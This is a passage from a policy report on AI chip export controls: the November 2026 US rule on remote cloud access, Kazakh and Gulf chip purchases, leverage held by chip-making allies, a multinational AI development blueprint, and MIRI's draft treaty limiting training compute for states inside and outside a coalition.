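The Act would also come too late for most of the chips now in use, and chips will be sold for another year before its first deadline. The March version applies to chips that someone re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, so it could cover an older chip when its owner resells it abroad. IAPS's software approach might work on such chips without new hardware, but the owner would have to install an update, which a smuggler will not do. The gap in coverage will last until the older chips wear out, which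 probably won't happen before the early 2030s.

The Chip Security Act's tracking system doesn't cover Huawei's chips, which will stay untracked unless China builds its own system. As Huawei's output grows, a rogue state will have less reason to take risks with tracked American chips.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. This would be much more effective against these three states than a location check, since a smuggled chip might never join a cluster. But it would give Washington something close to an off switch for chips in other countries' data centres. Governments from the Gulf to Central Asia that didn't trust the United States with that power would have a good reason to buy from Huawei.

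## The US rule of November 2026 on remote use of AI chips

Location checks don't stop a customer in Moscow from renting a chip that sits in Malaysia, where its owner declared it. Such rentals were legal for most of the time that the United States has restricted AI chips, because export controls apply to goods that cross a border, and a customer who rents computing power never receives the chips.

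In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed that view in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a data centre could therefore serve customers in countries where shipping the chips required a licence. In November 2023, BIS began to require a licence for AI chips sold to any company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, even if the company operated elsewhere. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that this requirement still applied. But a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, which needed a licence to buy the chips, could still rent them from a Malaysian company.

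Iran and North Korea had less freedom to rent AI chips than China did, because separate US sanctions ban American companies from selling them most services. Those sanctions do not bind foreign cloud companies in the same way.

### Earlier attempts

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and report those who trained large AI models that could help with hacking. The department had not adopted the proposal when Trump took office a year later and revoked the executive order that had called for the reports on AI training.

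BIS introduced a narrower version in January 2026, when it eased its policy on selling some Nvidia chips to China. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must give BIS lists of intended remote users with links to Russia, Iran, North Korea and five other places. Such lists help against companies that use their real names, but North Korea's IT workers have already got past identity checks at foreign employers.

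The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, was much more ambitious. It would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, with exceptions for allies and small orders. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, buyers of some exports to close allies would have had to promise not to rent the computing power out to unapproved countries. The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, when most of the rule was due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

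The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would change the underlying law to let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access, as it does for exports. The bill's definition of remote access includes reckless or negligent access, but only where the access poses a serious risk to national security, according to the bill-summary site BillTrack50. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, after less than 15 minutes of debate. All the votes against came from Republicans, and the bill authorised no new money, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where a matching Senate bill had been waiting since December 2025. It has not become law, and PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed it with the committee in August 2026.

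### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore acted under its existing powers. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout because an executive order replaced the older term, but it covers ordinary AI chips. It formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including the restriction on model parameters.

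The new rule attaches a condition to the chips. Anyone who exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if three things are true:

1. The chips will go into a data centre that provides computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries.
2. The amount is "significant", which means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in US export rules.
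3. The supplier knows this at the time of the transaction.

The rule covers more than 20 countries, including Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*) and Russia (CadNews, *US Moves to Close Loophole*). The data centre itself can be in any foreign country.

The table applies the rule to an imaginary Russian company that wants to rent H100s. One thousand H100s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million.

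| What the company does | Licence needed under the rule? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rents 500 chips at one site in Malaysia | No | 7.9 million TPP is below the threshold |
| Rents 500 at each of two linked sites | Yes | Linked sites count together |
| Rents 500 from each of two unconnected providers | Probably not | Each provider stays below the threshold |
| Rents 1,000 through its subsidiary in Dubai | Yes | The ultimate parent is Russian |
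| Takes over 1,000 chips that a Malaysian bank used before | Yes | The rule covers later changes of use |
| Rents 1,000 through a front company | Only if the supplier or operator knows | The rule depends on knowledge |
| Rents 1,000 in Virginia | No | The chips never leave the United States |

The last row matters mainly for China, since other sanctions restrict what American companies can sell to the three states. Two members of Congress tried to address it in June 2026 by introducing the Cloud Security Act. The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026), which is a much weaker control than requiring a licence.

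In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a company cannot avoid liability by deliberately ignoring warning signs. The rule also requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign fabs to investigate who owns and controls their customers. But a provider that checks carefully and is still deceived by a good forgery has not knowingly done anything wrong.

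Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. An operator that carries on without one may "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a growing company that wants Nvidia's next chips, but weaker for an operator that has all the chips it needs and plans to run them until they wear out.

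BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows. This exemption could be hard to enforce, because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and an operator would have to know what its customer was running to tell whether the exemption applied.

### The threshold in chips and days

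BIS does not express the threshold as a number of chips, so the following conversion is a rough calculation and has no official standing. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, that gives

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP.

The threshold therefore equals

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

At the 40 percent utilisation assumed earlier, 760 H100s do about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> useful operations a second. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would take

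10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (3 × 10<sup>17</sup>) ≈ 3.3 million seconds, or about 39 days.

At $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $2.1 million. A company in North Korea could reach MIRI's limit in less than six weeks with computing power that the November rule would let a foreign provider sell it without a licence, though other sanctions might forbid the sale.

The threshold also limits how fast a customer can compute, but not for how long. A customer that rented 760 H100s for a year would pay about $20 million and get 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, nearly half the compute used to train GPT-4. The next table shows how long larger runs would take, both for this customer and for one that rented the same amount from each of ten providers and could combine it perfectly.

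| Training run | 760 H100s | 7,600 H100s from ten providers |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 39 days | 4 days |
| 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (about GPT-4) | 2.1 years | 11 weeks |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 53 years | 5 years |

The threshold is a tight limit for a Chinese company trying to keep up with OpenAI. The company would need about 100,000 H100s to finish the largest training run in five months, which is more than 130 times the number it can rent without a licence. It would also have trouble hiding a rental of that size. BIS designed the rule with such companies in mind, and it should work fairly well against them.

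The same allowance is much more useful to a small state. It would be enough to run 11 of the 64-chip installations that Moonshot recommends for serving Kimi K3, or to fine-tune all of that model's parameters. BIS states that the rule prevents the use of chips at a level that can train or run advanced models, but this overstates the rule's effect, at least on running them.

The Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders was even more generous. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, an earlier alert from Wiley, puts the limit at 26,900,000 TPP a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s. Buyers in embargoed countries could not use the exception, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But both administrations apparently saw a cluster of a thousand or so chips as a minor risk. That is reasonable if the aim is to keep America's lead over China, but for Manheim's purpose it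 is reasonable only as long as a dangerous system needs far more computing power than such a cluster can supply.

If training efficiency triples every year, 760 H100s will be able to do in three years what takes about 20,000 today. If it grows 1.6× a year, they will match about 3,100 of today's H100s. BIS can lower the threshold, but each cut would bring more ordinary customers under the rule and give BIS more applications to read.

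### Front companies and split orders

The easiest way around the rule is to lie about who the customer is. A front company in a country outside the group could rent 5,000 chips, supposedly for drug research, and give its North Korean owner a password. The rule treats this as a violation if the provider knows about it, and requires the provider to ask about indirect ownership. But a local businessman can own the front company outright and take orders and money from someone in Pyongyang, in which case there is no North Korean ownership to find.

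Supporters can fairly reply that renting is easier to stop than smuggling once someone discovers it. A provider can cut off a customer within minutes, but nobody can recover a server from Russia. A provider also has payment records and can see how heavily a customer is using the chips, so someone who claims to be doing drug research but runs 5,000 chips at full capacity for two months should attract questions.

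The reply is much weaker if the customer needs the chips only briefly. A state could finish a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on 5,000 H100s in about six days, copy the model to a hard drive and abandon the account. The Mumbai drug company's five months of shipments became public only afterwards, so it would be unwise to count on discovery within a week.

A customer that splits its order does not need a false identity. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count as linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. This stops one provider from dividing a large cluster on paper. The definition probably does not cover a customer that rents 700 chips from each of ten unrelated providers. No provider would see the whole order, and the rule does not create a central register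 of customers that BIS could use to add up the parts.

But using the parts together is difficult. In normal training, chips exchange huge amounts of data after every step, and the internet is far too slow for this. Researchers have developed methods in which each cluster works alone for many steps before sharing its results. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model this way on machines spread over three continents, but that model took less than a tenth of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The four days and 11 weeks in the table's last column are therefore optimistic for the customer, perhaps by a wide margin.

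Work that can be split into independent parts does not have this problem. Ten providers could each run copies of a downloaded model that look for software flaws, and the copies would hardly need to communicate. Reinforcement learning falls in between because the model's attempts at tasks can run in many places, but one cluster has to collect the results and update the parameters. The threshold therefore protects better against a state that wants to train a new model from scratch than against one that wants to use or improve a published model.

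### Clouds outside the United States

The rule applies to foreign companies because the United States claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and sold to a company in Kazakhstan remains under US export rules, and so does a foreign-made server that contains it. Morrison Foerster points out that the new control applies however small the share of American content. A data centre operator may therefore need a licence even if it has never dealt with an American company.

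The rule has a broad legal scope. If Yandex used Russia's recent decree on foreign data centres to rent more than the equivalent of 760 H100s in one of them, the owner would need a US licence. But BIS cannot enter a foreign data centre without the host's consent, and it cannot easily collect a fine from a company with no American assets. Its main power is to stop the company from getting more chips.

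The rule's legal position is not completely secure either. Morrison Foerster calls some of its claims about the status of past rentals significant but contestable. For 17 years BIS held that cloud computing was outside its rules, and companies that relied on this have a decent argument that their old contracts were lawful. The Remote Access Security Act would give the new control a firmer legal basis by naming remote access in the statute.

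American law would have little effect on a Chinese provider that rented out Huawei chips in China. Those chips are scarce, but the equivalent of 760 H100s is less than 0.1 percent of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, and the Chinese government could spare that much whenever it wanted. China would need its own rule and inspectors to prevent such rentals, so Manheim's premise about clouds requires China's cooperation as well as America's.

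### Enforcement and its defenders

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that restrictions on remote access should match those on shipping the chips. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that China had exploited such loopholes for years. Both points are sound, because an embargo that forbids buying a chip but allows unlimited renting of it makes little sense, and a rule with gaps is better than no rule.

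The harder problem is finding violations. BIS was already short of resources for tracking physical chips, and it now also has to assess the customer lists of data centres worldwide. Even the Remote Access Security Act would give it more duties without more inspectors. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions how much new licence requirements can achieve compared with better enforcement of the old ones. The outlet is small and gives no staffing figures, but the doubt is reasonable.

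The rule deals with this partly by making companies do the first checks. That should work well at the big American cloud companies, which have large legal departments. Smaller foreign providers have less experience with US export law and may need a lot of help, which they may not get. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. A state looking for 760 chips would start with the least careful provider.

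The rule also requires licences to ship AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS considers chips likely to be diverted. Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if their suppliers file reports. Bureaucracy Times notes that BIS did not publish its evidence for each country. India is not on the list, although the largest documented shipment of AI servers to Russia came from there.

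Finally, BIS threatens countries as well as companies. If a government tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from that country, require new licences for its chips or downgrade its status under the export rules. This could achieve more than hiring a few extra inspectors, because a government can get the customer records of every data centre on its territory, which BIS cannot do. The threat's effect depends on how much the government values future access to American chips, and on whether the United States is willing to punish a country that it also wants as a customer.

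## Non-frontier states as buyers and gatekeepers: Kazakhstan, the Gulf and the chip-making allies

Most of the governments these controls depend on are not rogue states. Kazakhstan and the Gulf monarchies want American chips and will accept conditions to get them. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply the machines, materials and factories needed to make them. None of these countries has a leading AI developer, but a careless buyer could rent computing power to a sanctioned neighbour that cannot buy the chips itself, and an embargo on chip-making tools works only if the countries that make the tools take part.

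### Kazakhstan in both AI coalitions

In the summer of 2026, Kazakhstan joined two rival AI coalitions within about three weeks. In late June, its AI minister signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to finished models. On 16 July, Kazakhstan and 28 other governments signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese-led body based in Shanghai. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* counts 25 signatories of Pax Silica, and Kazakhstan is the only one that also belongs to WAICO.

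In August, the Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters report that the US State Department had drafted a letter warning 35 countries that they could not belong to both coalitions. The draft tells them to "choose deliberately", according to Outlook Business. The department had not publicly adopted this position when The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) came out a week later. Washington might hesitate to force the choice on Kazakhstan, which, according to the same article, mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and was the origin of 28 percent of the uranium delivered to American reactor operators.

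The United States has leverage too, because Kazakhstan needs its chips. Both of the country's national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200, and Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence before it could start the first. It plans to build much more computing capacity than it has now. *Kazakhstan signs $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird* (Stan, 2026) describes agreements worth up to $10 billion with Firebird, an American data-centre company. The minister wants 100,000 AI chips from this project, but the main site is still under construction.

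### Freedom Holding's B300 order

The order that matters most for Russia is a smaller one from the Kazakh financial group Freedom Holding. Its head, Timur Turlov, announced in October 2026 that it was ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. At eight chips per server, that would be up to 2,400 chips, which match about 5,500 H100s at 16-bit arithmetic. That is about three fifths of the computing power that the Mumbai drug company shipped to Russia in 2024. At the 40 percent utilisation assumed earlier, the full cluster could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in less than six days, or a run the size of GPT-4's in three and a half months.

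Freedom also wants to build a $2 billion "sovereign AI hub" with 100 megawatts of power and to open a public cloud in 2027. The $2 billion is only a preliminary estimate, according to EconoTimes' *Freedom Holding Targets 2027 GPU Cloud Launch in Kazakhstan* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Freedom Holding plans a $2bn Kazakhstan AI hub*, reports Turlov's claim that demand is already twice the capacity of the hub's first stage. The plan for the first B300 cluster is firmer. PrimaMedia's *Freedom Holding Corp. Тимура Турлова* gives its size as about 4 megawatts, roughly what 300 B300 servers draw, and its start date as the second quarter of 2027, while Stan gives the first quarter.

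On 26 November, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told Putin at Sberbank's AI conference in Moscow that Russian companies in Kazakhstan "can rely on our comprehensive assistance". AsiaOne reports that he welcomed Sberbank and Yandex in particular and called Yandex the biggest employer in Kazakhstan, presumably counting its taxi drivers and couriers. Kommersant reports that Sberbank's chief executive, who was born in Soviet Kazakhstan, regularly discusses AI with Tokayev.

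Kazakhstan's planned cloud could undermine efforts to keep AI chips from Russia. Russia is short of chips and now lets its companies use foreign data centres, and Kazakhstan, a friendly neighbour, is about to open a cloud with some of the best chips Nvidia sells. Russian companies could use those chips without smuggling them, and a location check would not detect this because the chips would still be in Kazakhstan.

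But nobody has shown that a Russian company has rented these chips or arranged to. Tokayev was talking about the Kazakh market as a whole, where Yandex has plenty of ordinary business. Turlov was born in Russia, but he gave up his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut his business ties there. Freedom's shares trade on Nasdaq, so it would risk a great deal by knowingly serving a sanctioned bank.

A small rental through a less obvious customer is more plausible. A B300 does about 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 54,000. The threshold in the American rule on remote use is therefore about 220 of these chips. A company with a Russian parent could rent 27 of Freedom's 300 servers before the rule required a licence. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on them would take about two months.

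The region has other possible hosts besides Kazakhstan. In Armenia, Firebird opened a site in August 2026 with 6,144 Nvidia B200 chips, equal to about 14,000 H100s. Constantin (2026), in *Armenia's new AI factory is a US export licence made physical*, argues that the American licence is the most important fact about the project. Licensing lets Washington decide whether the chips arrive and on what terms. Once they arrive, much depends on how carefully the operator checks its customers and whether the host government wants it to.

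### Chips approved for the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are buying on a much larger scale. In May 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year and supported plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Two months later, *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) noted that the two governments were still working out the security measures.

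The approvals that followed were smaller. The table draws on TweakTown's *NVIDIA AI GPUs on their way to the UAE*, The Nightly's *Nvidia stock climbs as US approves chip sale to the UAE*, Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) and the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The last column is a rough conversion based on 16-bit speed.

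| Approved | Buyer | Amount | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under President Biden | Microsoft, for the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | 6,800 |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, for the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | 19,000 |
| By October 2025 | American customers such as Oracle, for the UAE | Several billion dollars' worth | Not published |
| November 2025 | G42, an Emirati AI company | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 |
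| November 2025 | Humain, a Saudi AI company | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 |

Most of these figures are limits on what a company is permitted to buy, and it may buy less or wait a long time for delivery. Only the first row describes chips that Microsoft said it had already obtained for the UAE. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it would ship the second batch as part of a planned $15.2 billion investment, according to the Associated Press's *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). G42 and Humain may have received many of their chips since then, but neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia publishes a running total.

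The licence conditions have changed as the buyers have. At first, the licences went to American companies, which would own the chips and answer to American courts. Microsoft also had to meet cyber and physical security requirements, Firstpost reports, though it did not disclose where in the UAE it would install the chips. Microsoft owns a minority stake in G42, and its vice chair sits on G42's board. This gives it some insight into the company, but it cannot choose G42's customers as a minority owner.

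In November 2025, the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain buy chips themselves if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". By July 2026, it had relaxed the rules further by moving the UAE to its highest export tier, which lets the Emirati government, G42 and several American companies import AI chips without individual licences, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.

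### Whether the conditions amount to monitoring of use

The Commerce Department has not published exactly what G42 and Humain have to report. Pietsch (2025) reports in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that BIS was still "engaging" with the two companies about the requirements when it approved the sales, and that it promised to monitor compliance. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, calls the requirements a "vague mandate" and wants the department to publish them.

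The publicly known conditions deal mainly with theft and diversion. Guards and good computer security make it harder to steal a chip or break into a data centre, and a report on customers can reveal a Chinese or Iranian tenant. None of this shows whether an approved customer is training a model that an international agreement would ban. On the public evidence, the conditions therefore control access to the chips without monitoring their use.

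They could become more than that without any new technology, because a cloud operator's own records are usually enough to detect a large training run, though not to tell what the model can do. Washington could require operators to report every customer whose monthly use of computing power, added up across providers, exceeds a set amount. The best time to demand this was when every shipment needed a licence. Now that the UAE's largest buyers no longer need a licence for each shipment, BIS would have to make a general rule or threaten to withdraw that privilege.

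### What the chip-making allies could withhold

The chip-making allies can apply controls themselves. The table lists what each could refuse to supply. The delays are rough estimates for buyers with ordinary stocks and no warning.

| State | What it could withhold | How soon AI chip production would suffer | What it has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines, spare parts and servicing | Years for new machines, months for servicing | Never allowed EUV sales to China; licences for advanced immersion machines since 2023 |
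| Japan | Photoresist, silicon wafers, coating machines | Months | Licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment since 2023 |
| South Korea | About 83 percent of high-bandwidth memory | Weeks to months | Mostly follows American rules on memory |
| Taiwan | About 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and most packaging | Weeks to months | TSMC dropped Huawei in 2020 under an American rule; Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list in 2025 |

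Most of these measures began with American pressure. The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 followed talks with Washington, and they matter because American law alone could not easily have covered every chip-making machine. Outlook Business lists export controls among the subjects Pax Silica covers, and both Japan and South Korea are members, so the group may make such coordination more regular.

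These four governments could do a lot against Iran, North Korea or Russia without American help. Their companies sell little to the three states, so a strict embargo would cost them almost nothing. They could also require foreign customers for chip-making machines to accept inspections, which would make it harder for a government to secretly build a fab with second-hand equipment.

Using the same power against a large economy is much harder. Japan tried a limited version in 2019, when it tightened controls on three chip-making materials for South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. South Korean companies ran down their stocks, found other sources and developed some substitutes, and chip production did not stop. The Netherlands fared worse in 2025, when it took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, and China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants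 in response. Carmakers soon warned of shortages, and the Dutch government suspended its order after seven weeks.

### Using the supply chain to restrain the leaders

Some people who want a halt to advanced AI would use this leverage against the leading countries themselves. In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues propose that a group of middle powers restrict trade with countries that pursue superintelligence and tighten the restrictions as more states join. Eventually even the United States and China would have a strong reason to stop and join the agreement.

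The supply chain makes this more plausible than it sounds. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone exceeds all the computing capacity that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. If Taiwan and South Korea stopped deliveries for a year, the growth of computing power would slow greatly. But the leading companies could still train models and improve their methods on the chips they have already installed.

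The larger obstacle is political. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and Taiwan could hardly stop supplying American companies while it needs American weapons. The Netherlands is less exposed, but ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, so Washington could interrupt production in retaliation. Each of these states can refuse to supply the world, but none can make an AI chip on its own. Such a plan is much more plausible if one of the two leading powers already wants a halt and the allies help it put pressure on the other.

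### The Oxford blueprint for a shared frontier project

Other writers want non-frontier states to build advanced AI together. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) use the term "AI bridge powers" for states that have good researchers and a fair amount of computing power but cannot stay at the frontier alone. They argue that unless these countries work together, they must either depend on American or Chinese models or fall behind. By pooling chips, researchers and data, the countries could "feasibly" produce frontier models of their own. The paper's precedents are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus.

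On computing power, the claim holds for a single model. In October 2025, the G7 countries without the United States had about 79,000 H100-equivalents in known AI clusters, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. At 40 percent utilisation, 79,000 H100s could complete a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in six months. But the chips belong to many owners who are using them for other things, and linking distant sites would slow them down. The European Union also planned five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each, which the blueprint expected by 2027. One gigafactory with chips as fast as the GB300 could do the run in about two months without pooling chips across borders.

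Staying at the frontier is a different matter. Abecassis and colleagues project what the leading companies will spend:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The EU's commitments of more than €20 billion would buy roughly one leading cluster at the price projected for 2028. A leading company has several, replaces them every few years and also pays for the experiments behind each model. The projections may also be too low, since the blueprint's notes cite Dario Amodei's expectation that a training run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. Abecassis and colleagues concede that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. They hope to compensate with better methods and point to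 DeepSeek and Mistral, which came close to the frontier for less money. But like Sberbank's models, these examples are better evidence that a developer can catch up than that it can lead.

The figures on talent call for similar caution. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. That total includes people who left for California years ago and earn far more there than a public project normally pays. Some might return for a cause they believed in, but the figure doesn't measure how many would.

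The partnership would also have to buy its chips. According to a note in the blueprint, access to enough computing power means, in practice, access to American-produced GPUs. A project meant to make its members independent would therefore depend on a large purchase from Nvidia and on Washington's continued permission. Egan recommends that the United States keep frontier training at home and with its closest allies, and offer other partners useful applications so that they have less reason to want their own frontier computing power. A partnership that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could bargain for more chips, because American chip companies need their machines and memory. But using its leverage this way would make it harder to use the same leverage to restrict anyone's AI development.

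The blueprint is therefore convincing that its members could build one good model, but much less convincing that they could stay at the frontier. Even one model could change the problem of rogue states, because it would give a dozen or more governments a stake in a powerful system and perhaps copies of its parameters. North Korea's hackers would then need to breach only the member with the weakest security.

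## A draft treaty: sanctions, norms and force against states that stay outside

No treaty limits how much computing power a developer may use to train an AI model, and none keeps AI chips from states that refuse such a limit. The most detailed proposal for such a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft for a coalition around the United States and China. MIRI presents its numbers as best guesses that negotiators would have to revise. The draft would let states that join (parties) keep and make AI chips under supervision, and it aims to deny both the chips and the machines that make them to states that stay outside (non-parties).

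### Limits on training and on clusters

The draft has three limits for training runs. The times in the table assume the 40 percent utilisation used earlier.

| Size of run | Rule for parties above this size | Time to reach it on 16 H100s | On 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Developers need approval before they start, and inspectors monitor the run | 18 days | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Ban on further training of models that existed before the agreement | 6 months | 3 days |
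| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Ban on all training | 5 years | 29 days |

MIRI assumes faster 8-bit arithmetic, so it expects 16 H100s to reach the first limit in about a week and the last in two years. It set the ban below the compute used to train some models that existed in 2025, because better methods will make models more capable for the same compute.

Parties would also have 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. It is still much stricter than the American rule on remote use, which starts at about 760 H100s, nearly 50 times as many. The draft measures clusters by memory as well as speed. Kimi K3 does not fit into the memory of 16 H100s, so a company running the best open-weight models on AI chips would normally have to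 register its cluster.

MIRI accepts that nobody can stop people from using models that are already public, but thinks governments can prevent large modifications to them. That is plausible inside the coalition, but a state outside it with only 100 H100s could reach the 10<sup>23</sup> limit in a month, and few intelligence agencies would notice 100 chips.

### What a non-party would lose

The coalition would normally refuse exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-parties, under a "presumption of denial". Exports to them of other chips made at 28 nm or below would also need its authorisation. These include the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, so a strict reading would give the coalition power over much of a non-party's economy. Losing these chips could hurt a country far more than losing AI chips, especially if it has little AI industry.

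The same article, read literally, could cut off Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state. MIRI suggests copying the arrangement used for nuclear control. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

Non-parties could still rent chips in the coalition's data centres, where inspectors would check what the chips were computing. This is a better defence against front companies than the American rule, which depends on the provider knowing who the customer is. A North Korean customer with perfect false papers would still fail an inspection if it trained a forbidden model. This defence depends on the inspections working, and MIRI thinks that for now they require people on site. MIRI also says the coalition could later ban rentals to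 non-parties, or even cut off their API access to AI models.

Parties would also have to stop their citizens and companies from helping prohibited research anywhere, whether by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. If a company in one country employed someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, each government would be responsible for stopping the part in its own country. The ban on publishing could matter most for rogue states, which depend on copying other people's methods.

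Under MIRI's draft treaty, states that joined would get access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters, technical help and money towards the costs of monitoring. States that refused could face import bans on their AI services and restrictions on raw materials for their AI industry. These terms might well persuade Kazakhstan, which already waits for American licences and wants to sell cloud services. They would have little effect on North Korea, which exports no AI services and would have to admit inspectors to receive the benefits.

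### How non-parties could undermine the agreement

Besides the "dash for the finish line", MIRI lists several ways in which states outside the coalition could cause trouble:

- They could host secret research for governments or companies inside it.
- They could attract researchers. So few people can advance frontier AI that even a handful might make a large difference.
- They could improve chips and algorithms until much smaller clusters became dangerous.
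- They could train a model more capable than any in the coalition, which would make merely running AI more dangerous.
- Their companies could undercut competitors that pay for safety and monitoring. Those competitors would then lobby their own governments not to join.
- Their companies could also lobby against joining, since they would keep the profits of getting close to superintelligence without paying for the damage it did.
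- Each of them would need watching. That cost could put off small countries, particularly early on, when there are few members to share it.

Most of these problems would come from rich, open economies. North Korea is unlikely to attract leading researchers or take customers from Microsoft. MIRI's estimates also suggest that other non-parties are more urgent than North Korea. It expects a Chinese company to catch up about six months after a halt by the United States alone, and the next developer to catch up perhaps a couple of years after a halt by both countries without global enforcement. It expects a state with few chips to take many years.

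If G42 in the United Arab Emirates bought all the chips that Washington approved for it in November 2025, it could complete a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in less than six months. MIRI therefore considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join the treaty, and it expects their trade with the United States and China to make this possible. That seems right, but the coalition would then have to persuade several friendly governments to join before Iran or North Korea became its main problem.

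### From intelligence to air strikes

The draft encourages parties to share intelligence about non-parties but does not require it, because few governments would promise to reveal what their intelligence agencies know. It also offers whistleblowers protection and asylum. If someone reported a suspicious site in a member state, the United States and China could together order a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. A non-party has not agreed to such inspections, so the coalition could only ask for a visit. A refusal would be weak evidence, since many governments would keep foreign inspectors out of a military base whatever was inside.

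If the coalition found a forbidden project, its members could respond with what the draft calls protective actions. Except in an emergency, these come after milder measures. The order is roughly:

1. trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council;
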